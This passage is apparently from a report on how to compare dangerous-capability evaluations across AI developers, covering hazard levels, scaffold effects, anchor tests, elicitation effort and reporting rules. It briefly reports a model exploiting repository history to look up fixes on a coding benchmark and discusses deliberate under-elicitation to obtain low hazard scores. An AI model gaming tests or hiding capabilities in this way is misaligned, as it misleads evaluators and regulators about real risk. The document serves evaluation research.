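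| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle alone | CB-2: replaces scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs a world-leading specialist |
| Most serious cyber level | Critical: develops exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, without human guidance | Tier 2: conducts whole operations autonomously, develops novel offensive capabilities and adapts to keep its access |
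| Level of the new model | High in biology and chemistry; Critical in cyber | CB-1; Tier 1 in cyber |

GPT-6 Astra is at Critical, OpenAI's top cyber level, while Mythos 5.1 is at the lower of Anthropic's two cyber tiers. GPT-6 Astra may be the better attacker, but the difference in definitions alone could produce this result. A model can reach Critical by developing exploits, even if it can't run a complete attack. Anthropic's Tier 2 seems to require a complete attack as well as new capabilities.

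The companies also tested different tasks. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 245 of 250 trials on Firefox's JavaScript engine, but it started from known crashes and the engine ran without the browser's outer defences. OpenAI's browser test required the model to find the flaws itself and ended with an attack on the official release. These results don't show how Mythos 5.1 would have done with 41 hours, web access and 64 helper agents.

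Test scores do not automatically determine a model's level. OpenAI calls its biology thresholds "indicative" and based several of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds for High, although OpenAI thinks two of those tests may be too easy to be informative. OpenAI classified the model as High as a precaution. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed it.

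A level combines an estimate of what the model can do with a decision about how much doubt to tolerate. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced before the release that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, based on evaluations and expert assessments. That is a lower standard than finding that the model has them. Two equally capable models could be at different levels because one company waited for stronger evidence.

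### What social moderation would take

Social moderation of the two companies' judgements would start with a shared set of levels. The companies would have to agree, for example, whether a novice has no scientific training or a science degree, and which protections make a target hardened. Each judge would give both a level and a degree of confidence, to keep estimates of capability separate from decisions to be cautious.

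Anthropic already uses something like a shared description within its own tests. Its experts rate a model's help with weapons development from 0, meaning nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, meaning rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Of three chemists, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it 0. A written scale evidently doesn't guarantee agreement, and with three judges, replacing one could change the result considerably.

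The judges would also need transcripts of the test runs, along with the prompts, tools, budgets and failed attempts. Developers shouldn't choose the transcripts, just as English examination boards learned not to let teachers choose the work that moderators re-marked. A random sample would be enough, with extra runs from near the boundary between levels.

Some of this material is too dangerous to publish, but OpenAI has shared confidential biological threat scenarios with selected outsiders, so controlled exchange is possible. Readability could be a bigger obstacle. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra reasons in a compressed style and uses some unclear phrases. Judges could still follow the commands it ran, but they might not be able to tell whether it understood a problem or got past it by luck.

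The next step is cross-judging. Each panel, together with independent experts, would have to judge runs from both companies, so that low scores from a strict panel aren't mistaken for a sign of a weak model. The judges would not be told whose model it was, unless the transcript makes that impossible to hide.

Suppose two panels each sort 60 runs into three levels and agree on 42 of them, or 70 percent. (These figures are made up.) Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A common measure that allows for this is Cohen's kappa:

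κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If p_e is 40 percent, κ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If one panel chose the higher level in 15 of the 18 disagreements, it is probably judging the risk more strictly, a difference the panels could discuss and correct. An even split would suggest that the descriptions are vague or the transcripts hard to interpret. Publishing the disagreements would let a regulator see which it was.

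Parts of this process already exist. Anthropic had independent experts grade research plans from five teams that used its model, and OpenAI had outside companies test GPT-6 Astra. But each company applied its own definitions and made the final decision about its own model. As a result, neither company's system card gives a hazard level that both companies' judges would recognise.

### Whether moderation is enough for policy

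The case for moderation is that many policy decisions are coarse. A regulator deciding whether two models need equally strong safeguards doesn't have to know which one scores 2 points higher on VCT. Experts can also weigh facts that a score leaves out, such as the missing protections in OpenAI's first browser attack, and they can start with existing runs.

The comparison works best when the evidence shows a model succeeding at a dangerous task, because a better scaffold could only strengthen that evidence. Judges from both companies could then agree that the model has the capability, even though they would have tested it differently.

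Reassuring findings are harder to moderate. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 partly because the model showed poor strategic judgement and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic says better scaffolds and prompts reduce these failings somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge persist. Its staff with scientific training also found they needed their own expertise to get useful answers. Judges who read only the transcripts have to guess how the model would have performed with more skilled users or another company's scaffold, and even if five judges agree, they may all be making the same guess.

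A risk level is also a fixed threshold, so differences in elicitation affect it more than they affect rankings. In a study by Ndzomga (2026) that Starace cites, predictions of absolute scores became less accurate when the scaffold changed, but the order of the systems stayed stable. Judgements against shared descriptions can also be badly wrong, as they were in the Iowa study of school tests.

Moderation is therefore probably enough to decide that two models both need strong safeguards. The judges can use it to certify that a model is below a threshold only if they can request more runs with the scaffold, budget and tuning effort that the other company used.

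## What standardized procedures could restore

Two developers' separate results can be compared by little more than expert judgement, mainly because nobody planned the tests for comparison. To make results comparable, an outside tester could run every model in the same scaffold with the same budget. Developers could instead keep their own set-ups and also run a small common test. They could also agree on how much effort to put into tuning a scaffold, rather than on which scaffold to use, or publish their test conditions in full.

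### One scaffold and one budget

In the simplest procedure, one organisation chooses the tasks, the scaffold and the budget, and runs every model under them. Terminal-Bench comes with a scaffold for this purpose, Terminus 2, which *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark's "model-agnostic reference agent". Terminus 2 requires the model to reply in a fixed format, with an analysis, a plan, the commands to run and a statement of whether the task is complete. It then sends the commands to a terminal and returns the output to the model.

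SWE-bench takes the same approach on its "Bash Only" leaderboard, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop with a command line. Its main leaderboard accepts any system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has started to test models itself. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it uses data that the models have not seen before and is beginning with large models that handle both images and text.

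Models that run the same tasks with the same scaffold and budget have taken the same test, so their scores need no linking. Linking becomes necessary when the tester replaces the tasks, for example because the old ones have leaked. New tasks written to the same blueprint and run in the same scaffold would be forms of a single test, so the tester could equate them. A fixed scaffold is the only one of these remedies that could restore equating. But the equated scores would describe what models can do in that scaffold, and an analyst would still need projection to predict scores in another.

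A plain scaffold doesn't necessarily hold strong models back. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which used mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 5 had 97.0 percent in September 2026, a DeepSeek model 96.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2. The three are only four tasks apart on a 500-task test. Even under identical conditions, the test now does little to distinguish top models, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new ones because scores have almost no room to rise.

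#### How a series breaks

A scaffold can't stay fixed for long, because developers keep training their models to use new tools. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that the organisation changed its scaffold, test environments and token limits on 12 February 2026, and that scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, re-ran the most important models and dropped earlier results from its default graph, rather than trying to convert the old scores. For each later change, it recorded whether it expected an effect on scores.

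In testing terms, Epoch AI ended one series and started another, and only the re-run models link the two. A model that nobody re-runs has no score in the new series. Human testing programmes can draw a new sample of pupils whenever they need to link two series, but a developer may have withdrawn an old model by the time a tester needs to re-run it.

Scale AI, a data company that also runs leaderboards, lists results from old and new test conditions together for its benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public programming tasks. For the original paper, Scale AI ran models in a scaffold called SWE-Agent with limits of $2 and 50 turns per task, and GPT-5 scored 23.3 percent. The company acknowledged that the limits held models back, so it started new runs with 250 turns and no cost limit. In the first of these, published in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 36.3 percent at high reasoning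 effort. The current board, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists it at 41.8 percent. The board shows results from the old limits in grey and puts a star next to models that ran in mini-SWE-agent instead of SWE-Agent, including all of the top five.

A reader who overlooks these marks can mistake a change of conditions for progress. OpenAI wrote that frontier models had improved from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on the public tasks in eight months. The lower figure matches GPT-5's score under the old limits. The higher one is far above the best score on Scale's leaderboard, 61.5 percent, so it presumably comes from a developer's own set-up. GPT-5 later scored 41.8 percent with more turns, no cost limit and possibly more reasoning. Measured from that score, the rise would be about 39 points instead of 57, or 1.7 logits instead of 2.6, so a third of the apparent progress disappears.

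Scale AI compared its two scaffolds before switching. The code page for its *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in mini-SWE-agent were comparable to those in SWE-Agent. This bridge study covered only one model, so γ remains unknown for every other model.

#### Equal conditions and unequal opportunity

Developers can fairly object that a common scaffold may suit a rival's model better than their own. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, provides the best evidence for this in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It ran every model in Terminus 2 to make the comparison fair. Scale ran two of the same models on the same public tasks in mini-SWE-agent, so the effect of choosing one fixed scaffold over another is visible. The scores are percentages:

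| Set-up | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2, run by CAIS | 56.7 | 50.5 | Claude, by 6.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent, run by Scale | 51.9 | 59.1 | GPT, by 7.2 |
| Each developer's own reported result | 53.4 | 57.7 | GPT, by 4.3 |

Each organisation tested the two models under equal conditions, yet the organisations ranked them in opposite order. The lead shifted by 13 points between the fixed scaffolds, more than chance should produce given that shift's margin of error of about 7 points.

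Cheating could explain some of the shift. The programming projects in these tasks come with their full history, where a model can look up the correct fix. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to the sites that host the code. Morph, a company that sells tools for AI programming, describes a user's report that Opus 4.6 exploited this loophole in 21 of 100 tasks in mini-SWE-agent. It isn't known whether Scale's runs had the same loophole. But Opus did worse on Scale's board than in CAIS's runs, so the loophole could explain the reversal only if GPT-5.4 exploited it much more than Opus did.

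CAIS also tested three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold:

| Model | Terminus 2 (%) | Codex (%) | Gain (points) | Gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 14.7 | 0.60 |

The older GPT-5 gained 25 points, but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 roughly matched or slightly exceeded Anthropic's reported results when run in Terminus 2. Terminus 2 therefore seems to lower the scores of OpenAI's models, especially the small ones, much more than those of Anthropic's models. Scale AI's comparison of two other scaffolds used only a Claude model, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

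In a hazard test, such a difference could hide a dangerous model. If SWE-Bench Pro measured a hazard and the danger threshold were 45 percent, GPT-5.4 nano would score well below the threshold in Terminus 2 but well above it in Codex, the scaffold an attacker would use.

One approach is to build a common scaffold that includes tools familiar to every model. Epoch AI gives models both a text editor in Anthropic's style and a tool for applying changes in OpenAI's style, because models from other developers often use one or the other. Another approach is to run each model in a fixed panel of scaffolds and report its best result. With the two fixed scaffolds, Opus 4.6's best score would be 56.7 percent and GPT-5.4's would be 59.1 percent, a gap well within the margin of error. This seems to describe the evidence more fairly than either leaderboard's ranking. But the best scaffold for a model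 may not be in the panel, so a low score still wouldn't show that the model is safe.

A tester who standardizes the scaffold must also choose how it connects to each model. Epoch AI reports that the developer MiniMax found a 23-percentage-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the one most testers use. OpenAI found a difference of up to 3 percent on SWE-bench Verified when it made a similar change. Sending requests to every model in the same format can therefore disadvantage some models, apart from any effect of the scaffold itself.

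### A shared anchor

Developers could keep their own tasks and scaffolds if they also ran a small common set of tasks in a common scaffold. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work at a command line, uses a looser version of this idea by pairing a new programming benchmark with an older, widely used one that it calls a "compatibility anchor". A better design would also include shared conditions, because shared tasks alone don't correct for differences between scaffolds. The survey cites an 18-point gap between scaffolds on one benchmark.

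Suppose developers A, B and C have two models each. Every developer has its own hazard tasks and its own scaffold, and all of them have access to the common tasks and the common scaffold. Call one model in one scaffold on one set of tasks a cell. Six models, four scaffolds and four sets of tasks make 96 cells, but most of them can stay empty. The earlier equation shows which ones matter:

logit P = θ(model) + δ(scaffold) + γ(model, scaffold) − b(task)

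The common scaffold is the reference, so δ and γ are zero there. Setting the difficulty of the common tasks to 0 fixes the origin of the scale. Each row of the table adds a group of runs to those in the rows above it.

| Runs added | Cells so far | What the analyst can now estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Own tasks in own scaffold | 6 | The gap between each developer's two models in its own set-up |
| Common tasks in common scaffold | 12 | θ for all six models, and δ − b for each developer, but not δ or b separately |
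| Common tasks in own scaffold | 18 | Each model's gain from its developer's scaffold, δ + γ, and the difficulty b of each developer's tasks |
| Common tasks in the other developers' scaffolds | 30 | The average gain δ from each scaffold across all six models, and γ for every model in every scaffold |

The 12-cell version is the smallest that connects the developers. It puts the six models on one scale, but the analyst can't tell whether a developer's high scores come from a good scaffold or easy tasks. With 18 cells, the analyst can separate the two, provided that a scaffold helps as much on the developer's own tasks as on the common ones.

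Some made-up results for developer A show how the calculation works. For simplicity, treat all the tasks in a set as equally hard.

| | Common tasks, common scaffold | Common tasks, A's scaffold | A's tasks, A's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A1 | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Model A2 | 50% | 73% | 84% |

A1 does 1.25 logits better on A's own test than on the common one. Without the middle column, an analyst couldn't tell whether this difference came from A's scaffold or from easier tasks. The middle column shows that A1 gains 0.61 logits from the scaffold, so A's tasks must be 0.65 logits easier than the common ones, allowing for rounding. A2 gains 0.99 logits from the scaffold, so the average gain is δ = 0.80, with γ = −0.19 for A1 and +0.19 for A2.

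The second model also provides a check. If A's tasks are 0.65 logits easier, A2 should succeed on 84 percent of them in A's scaffold, which is the rate A reported. If A had reported 95 percent for A2, the same tasks would appear 1.95 logits easier. The analyst would then suspect that A had tuned the set-up on the tasks in its test, or that the scaffold helps A2 more on A's tasks than on the common ones.

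#### What the anchor costs

With 30 common tasks and ten runs of each, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 0.12 logits for those tasks. The standard error for a model's gain from its developer's scaffold is about 0.16 logits, small enough to detect an effect of half a logit. The 12 cells with common tasks in the 18-cell design would need 3,600 runs in total. Ge and colleagues cite an average cost of $350 to $500 for one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, the anchor runs would cost a few thousand dollars. At $300 per run, the limit that Epoch AI set for unsolved mathematical problems, they would cost over a million. The cost per run of long hazard exercises could fall anywhere between these two rates.

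Those errors describe the 30 tasks in the anchor, and a different 30 might give different results. Statistical models can allow for this by treating the tasks as a sample from a larger pool. NIST applied one such model, the generalized linear mixed model, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

#### What the anchor can link

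Existing data on programming fill parts of the design. *Failure as a Process* (2026) ran seven models in each of three scaffolds, including Terminus 2, on Terminal-Bench. By the formula given earlier, its 21 combinations of model and scaffold provide 12 independent checks on whether scaffold effects are additive. CAIS's results cover five models in a common scaffold, three of which were also tested in their developer's own scaffold. For those three, the average gain δ is 0.42 logits, and γ ranges from −0.26 for GPT-5.4 to +0.17 for nano. An analyst who had tested only GPT-5.4 in both scaffolds and applied its gain to nano would underestimate nano's performance in Codex by 0.43 logits, or about 11 points.

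The 18-cell design would support calibration between the developers' own tests if their tasks measure the same ability. The analyst could convert each system's score to the scale of the common tasks without asking any developer to give up its best set-up. The 30-cell design would also support projection, since it shows how much the gain from an unfamiliar scaffold varies between models. With only six models, a projection for a seventh would have a wide margin of error.

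But the anchor ranks models by θ, their ability in the common scaffold, so it has the main weakness of a fixed scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank above GPT-5.4 if the common scaffold were Terminus 2, but below it if the scaffold were mini-SWE-agent. Ge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between abilities estimated from Terminus 2 alone and from many scaffolds, but this is reassuring only for models far apart in ability. The best response is to publish two results on the common tasks, one from the common scaffold and one from the developer's own, much as ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. If both results support the same decision, the choice of scaffold doesn't affect it. If they support different decisions, a regulator assessing hazard should give more weight to the higher result.

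Common tasks also have to stay secret. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its tasks in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). If one developer's models had seen the anchor tasks and another's had not, the analyst would overestimate the first developer's models and conclude that that developer's hazard tests were harder than they are. An independent body could hold the tasks, replace some each year and run them itself, which would also prevent a developer from making less effort on the anchor tasks than on its own test.

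If rival developers refuse to exchange models or scaffolds, each could test the same few open-weight models, which anyone can download. If developer A ran two such models on the common tasks in both scaffolds, and on its own tasks in its own scaffold, it could supply estimates of δ and b without revealing its scaffold, tasks or unreleased models. Open-weight models also remain available after their developers stop supporting them, whereas OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.4 from Codex in August 2026, according to Morph. However, open-weight models may be too weak to complete the hardest hazard tasks in any scaffold, and their results would then not show how much a scaffold helps a stronger model on those tasks.

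### Standard effort

A regulator who wants to know what an attacker could get out of a stolen model cares more about the best scaffold than about a shared one. For that purpose, developers could standardise how they search for a scaffold and let the resulting scaffolds differ. They might agree, for example, to spend at least three engineer-weeks tuning on a set of development tasks and no others. After that minimum, they could stop once several changes in a row had failed to raise the development score by more than its margin of error. They would then freeze the set-up and run it once on fresh tasks, with a stated inference budget.

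The minimum guards against a developer that hopes for a low hazard score and stops tuning early. Using separate development tasks guards against the opposite error, overestimating a model by fitting the set-up too closely to the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies, warns of this error. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) shows how to avoid it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers split the tasks into two sets balanced by difficulty, with 36 for development and 53 for the final test. AI agents then used the development tasks to improve the scaffold, starting from an unmodified Terminus 2 with GPT-5.5 as the model.

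The split is needed because picking the best-scoring scaffold inflates its score. One run through 36 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points near a 50 percent success rate. If a developer tries ten equally good scaffolds with independent errors, the highest score will be, on average, about 13 points above the true rate. That advantage should vanish on fresh tasks. A stopping rule also needs repeated runs, because a single run will often make a useless change look like a gain or a useful one look like a loss. The final score is also imprecise, since one run through 53 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points.

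Morph describes a submission to SWE-Bench Pro that lacked this separation. A team reported solving 570 of the 731 public tasks and then asked Scale not to publish the result. It said that it had written seven of its solutions after failing the same tasks earlier, and that 371 records contained traces matching later versions of the code or the public tests. Such a score can't be compared with one from a team that never saw its test tasks.

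If the developers run their frozen set-ups on the same fresh tasks with the same inference budget, their scores can be compared directly as measures of what each system can do after a given amount of tuning. If the tasks differ, the scores still need an anchor to be calibrated. Either way, the scores don't show what a model could do in a rival's scaffold, but they make the lower bounds on capability more comparable, which helps anyone deciding whether to trust a reassuring result.

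But teams that spend equal time on a model may not elicit its capabilities equally well. A developer's engineers know their own model's habits, so they may achieve more in three weeks than outsiders would. A developer that hopes for a low score could also record three weeks of half-hearted work, and the log wouldn't reveal it. The most convincing safeguard is to have another team try to beat the developer's score. Suppose the developer's score on development tasks rises from 30 to 41 percent in the first week, to 45 in the second and to 46 in the third. If an outside team then spends a fourth week on the model and reaches 47 percent, more work would probably add little. If it reaches 60, the developer stopped too soon, even though its own scores had nearly levelled off.

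AI agents might make tuning repeatable. A tester could give the same agent the same number of tokens to tune each model, instead of counting engineer-weeks. But an agent built on one developer's model may be better at tuning that developer's models, which would bring back the interaction between model and elicitation at the tuning stage.

### Full reporting

Standardized reporting would require the least change from developers, because they could keep their own set-ups and tuning methods. For each result, they would state the model and scaffold versions, prompt, tools, budget, safeguards, number of attempts, scoring rule and tuning effort. They would also report results for each task and the tokens used at each success, so that others could plot score against budget.

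Some leaderboards already do part of this. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, hosted at Princeton University, lists the scaffold and the model in separate columns. It also converts reasoning settings into budgets for models from companies other than OpenAI, with 1,024 tokens for low, 2,048 for medium and 4,096 for high. Without this conversion, "high" may mean much more reasoning for one developer's model than for another's.

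*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a programming leaderboard that now shows how the top models' scores change with reasoning effort. The leaderboard also runs each model three times and reports pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one run, and pass^3, the share solved in all three. These figures can distinguish models with the same average score. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest gets 50 percent on both. A model with an even chance of solving each task has the same average, but gets about 88 percent on pass@3 and 13 percent on pass^3. An attacker who can keep trying would prefer the second model because it solves more tasks at least once.

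Two set-ups can achieve similar scores at very different costs. Morph summarises an experiment by researchers at imec, a Belgian research institute, who ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 64 programming tasks. The model solved 33 in Codex for $22.80 of computing time and 32 in Claude Code for $45. Reporting only the scores would make the two set-ups look equivalent, even though Codex would have had the advantage under a $25 spending limit.

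Disclosing test settings does not by itself create a statistical link between scores. If one developer used 50 turns and another 250, readers can tell that the scores aren't comparable, but not how much to adjust them. Morph warns against comparing developers' self-reported SWE-Bench Pro results with Scale's board but considers the self-reported results comparable to each other, even though each developer used its own scaffold. CAIS's runs give little support for that assumption, since OpenAI's models gained up to 25 points from Codex while Anthropic's models seemed to gain nothing from Anthropic's set-up.

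Full reporting does allow better-informed social moderation. It also allows comparison at a matched budget when two developers happen to have used the same tasks and scaffold, and it gives statisticians the labels they need to estimate scaffold effects. Developers may object that detailed reports of hazard tests would help attackers and competitors. They could give the sensitive parts to a regulator or an independent panel under confidentiality and publish the rest, since a token limit or the number of attempts reveals little that an attacker could use.

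### What current rules and guidance require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to a binding rule on elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the code, which covers how companies that sign the safety and security chapter test for severe risks. They must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. These methods must also "match both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use context", for example by adapting the scaffold, tools, prompts and amount of computing used during the test.

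According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including requests for information and recalls, start on 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

This provision sets a standard for effort but leaves developers free to choose different conditions, so it may even make results harder to compare. OpenAI would comply by testing GPT-5.4 nano in something like Codex, and Anthropic by testing its models in a scaffold that suits them. Each result would then better reflect the hazard from that model, but the test conditions would differ more. The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that another team could repeat a developer's test and get much the same result, but this doesn't make different developers'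 results comparable.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST requested comments by 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United States, Britain and the EU, still linked to that draft in July 2026 and built its own advice on it. NIST uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation.

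The Network says testers should always score outputs with the same criteria and graders, but "how strictly generation should be standardised" depends on the purpose of the test. A tester comparing how well one prompt works should hold it constant, whereas a tester looking for the limit of a model's ability may need a different prompt for each model. Testers who adjust their set-up should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. These practices would make scoring comparable and ensure that tuning is disclosed, but they would not make test conditions comparable. The document does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents, including scaffold design.

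STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a proposed disclosure standard written with chemical and biological tests in mind. Following it makes moderation easier, but two developers could both follow it and still run incompatible tests.

A later NIST draft moves further from testing under common conditions. In August, NIST (2026) invited comments on AI 200-2, a framework that, according to ANSI (2026), helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital and a bank may well need different tests, but more tailor-made tests leave a regulator comparing hazards across developers with more scales to link.

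Developers can test their models both with best-effort elicitation and under equal conditions. A rule could keep the EU's demand for state-of-the-art elicitation and add a short common test, which each developer would run once in a common scaffold and once in its own. In the three-developer example, this would add 12 cells. The developers' own tests would still show how dangerous each model might be when used by skilled people, and the runs of the common test would show how far the results of those tests can be placed on one scale.
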